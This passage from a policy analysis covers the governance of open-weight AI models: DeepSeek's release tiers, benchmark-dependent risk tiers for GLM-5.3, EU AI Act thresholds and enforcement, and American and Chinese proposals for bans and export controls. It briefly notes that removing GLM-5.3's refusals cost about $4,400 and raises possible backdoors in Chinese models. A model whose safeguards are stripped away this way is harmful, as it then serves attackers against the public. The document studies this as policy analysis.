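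DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or above. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese-language *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. These rules are voluntary and internal. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests, and outsiders cannot yet check whether the committee has ever refused a release.

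Under the rule, GLM-5.3's tier depends on which test is used. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That score would put GLM-5.3 at the closed frontier and in L3. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, well above Kimi K3's 32.2% but far below Mythos 5's 78.0%, which would put it in L2. ExploitBench is probably the better guide because it tests building an attack, which is closer to the harm than finding a flaw. But a company that sees the scores first can choose the test that gives its model the tier it wants.

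DeepSeek's lowest tier, L1, also covers more capable models over time, because once any company publishes a stronger model, every weaker one moves into L1. When a model as capable as Mythos 5 becomes downloadable, equally capable models will need only slightly more scrutiny than an ordinary release. This follows from the marginal risk argument, but it means that the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk of many releases has moved the threshold, which would partly correct for this.

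### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, so it has to disclose more than many open releases have.

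The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model because of what it can do. A common estimate of the amount is

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, so it would cross the automatic threshold at roughly 42 trillion training tokens. A dangerous model trained efficiently could therefore stay below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice it and act.

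Developers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. They have to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Some of these duties are hard to apply or pointless when the weights are public. A developer that cannot see how people use its model will learn of serious incidents only if others report them, and protecting the weights against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

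Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model also loses the exemption if its licence restricts use once a product has a certain number of users. The revenue condition on GLM-5.3 looks similar, so a model with that licence might not qualify even below the threshold.

Under the law, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is large. Tse and colleagues summarise the test as a significant change in the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of more than a third of the original training computation. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 cost about $4,400, which buys only a tiny fraction of that computation. By that measure, the person most likely to make a published model dangerous would not count as its provider.

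Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

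For a closed model, this comes close to combining monitoring and inspection. The provider continues to monitor its users, and a public authority can have someone else examine the model even if the company objects. It is uncertain how deeply they could examine it, because the Act doesn't specify white-box access in every case.

For an open-weight model, the power to inspect adds little, since the Commission can download the weights like anyone else, though it might still need the developer's training data and test records. The power to recall would be mostly ineffective. The Commission could order a developer to stop distributing the weights and press European hosts to remove them, but copies on private machines would keep working. Because the Act does not require the Commission's approval before publication, the Commission can use its strongest remedy only after the weights are public, when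 it is too late to recall every copy.

### American policy

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights because it found too little evidence that they added enough risk to justify limits. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the risks grew. The strongest open-weight model at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, so its conclusion concerned models much weaker than those of 2026. CAISI's tests of GLM and Kimi models are the kind of monitoring the agency wanted, but the government has not announced thresholds for judging the results.

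In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the only American rule written specifically for model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but did not cover published weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to apply, and Cheung and Wang (2026) found in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nothing had replaced it by August. The order that shut down Fable 5 relied on older export powers and targeted access to a model that only its provider could run.

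A voluntary government review of new frontier models began in 2026 and reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. If so, it misses the models that nobody can withdraw after release. One reason may be that the review depends on developers' cooperation and most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, though that doesn't explain leaving out American ones such as Amazon.

By July, discussion in Washington had shifted towards Chinese models. Cheung and Wang report that the proposals included banning models based on their country of origin and requiring labels that state it. Axios wrote in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they began to rival closed ones.

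### Chinese policy

The Chinese government encourages companies to publish weights, although it controls much of what people can read online. Cheung and Wang attribute this mainly to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense. It also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their chips to a model when they have its weights.

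Openness also serves foreign policy. In July, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to help developing countries get access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. At home, the army or a ministry needs the weights to run a model offline on secret data and to keep a foreign company from cutting it off.

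Chinese scholars and officials also worry about losing control of strong models. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would register basic technology with the government and release it. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. The most sensitive technology would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could reveal how to make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion about computer flaws would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3.

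None of this is law yet. Cheung and Wang found only a series of meetings at which the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Tse and colleagues report that a national standards committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and to tell users about the risks. The committee cannot make users of private copies comply.

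In July, a month before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, one of its engineers told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changed little, because most people lack the hardware to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has better models. The argument is reasonable for rival states but weaker for criminals, who can rent hardware for one attack.

### Could a ban or export controls be enforced?

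The United States would have some serious reasons to ban the use of Chinese open-weight models, including slanted answers, possible backdoors and dependence on Chinese companies for the next version. These are good reasons to keep a model out of a power station or a defence contractor, but they apply less to a student or a translation service.

The ban would do little against hackers. A criminal abroad would ignore it, while a law-abiding company such as Hugging Face would lose the model it used to investigate an attack. A rule based on origin would also fail to cover an American model with the same dangerous capabilities.

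The government could enforce a ban against its own agencies, its contractors and the large hosts, because they are few and easy to find. That would end most convenient US use of the biggest models. But the government couldn't see private copies, and it would struggle to identify derivatives, whose names may not show their origin. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer which base model a derivative came from, but someone who wants to hide the connection can defeat them. A labelling rule would have the same problem, though honest developers could comply easily.

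The United States could use export controls to require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. It would need to change or get around the exception for material that is already public, and developers would probably challenge the rule in court as a limit on speech, as programmers did in the 1990s when the government restricted the export of encryption software. The courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. Even if the rule survived, it would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor but would not affect Chinese models such as Kimi. Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang describe these models as a technology that is hard to block through American regulation.

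China could impose export controls on the strongest open models, because Chinese companies develop them. It already has a list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In 2020 it added some recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave the government a say in the sale of TikTok. Adding the weights of frontier models would require little legal change. But China would lose the influence and outside help that openness now brings, so the government is unlikely to add them unless it comes to see published models as a danger to China itself.

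Regulating the publication of models is much easier for a government than regulating their use, because it involves only a few companies, each of which needs thousands of chips and employs well-known people, rather than everyone who owns or rents a suitable machine. But regulating publication works only if every country with a capable developer takes part. If nine developers obey and a tenth publishes a model of the same strength, attackers can use that model, and the rule's effect on the other nine is mainly that they lose customers.
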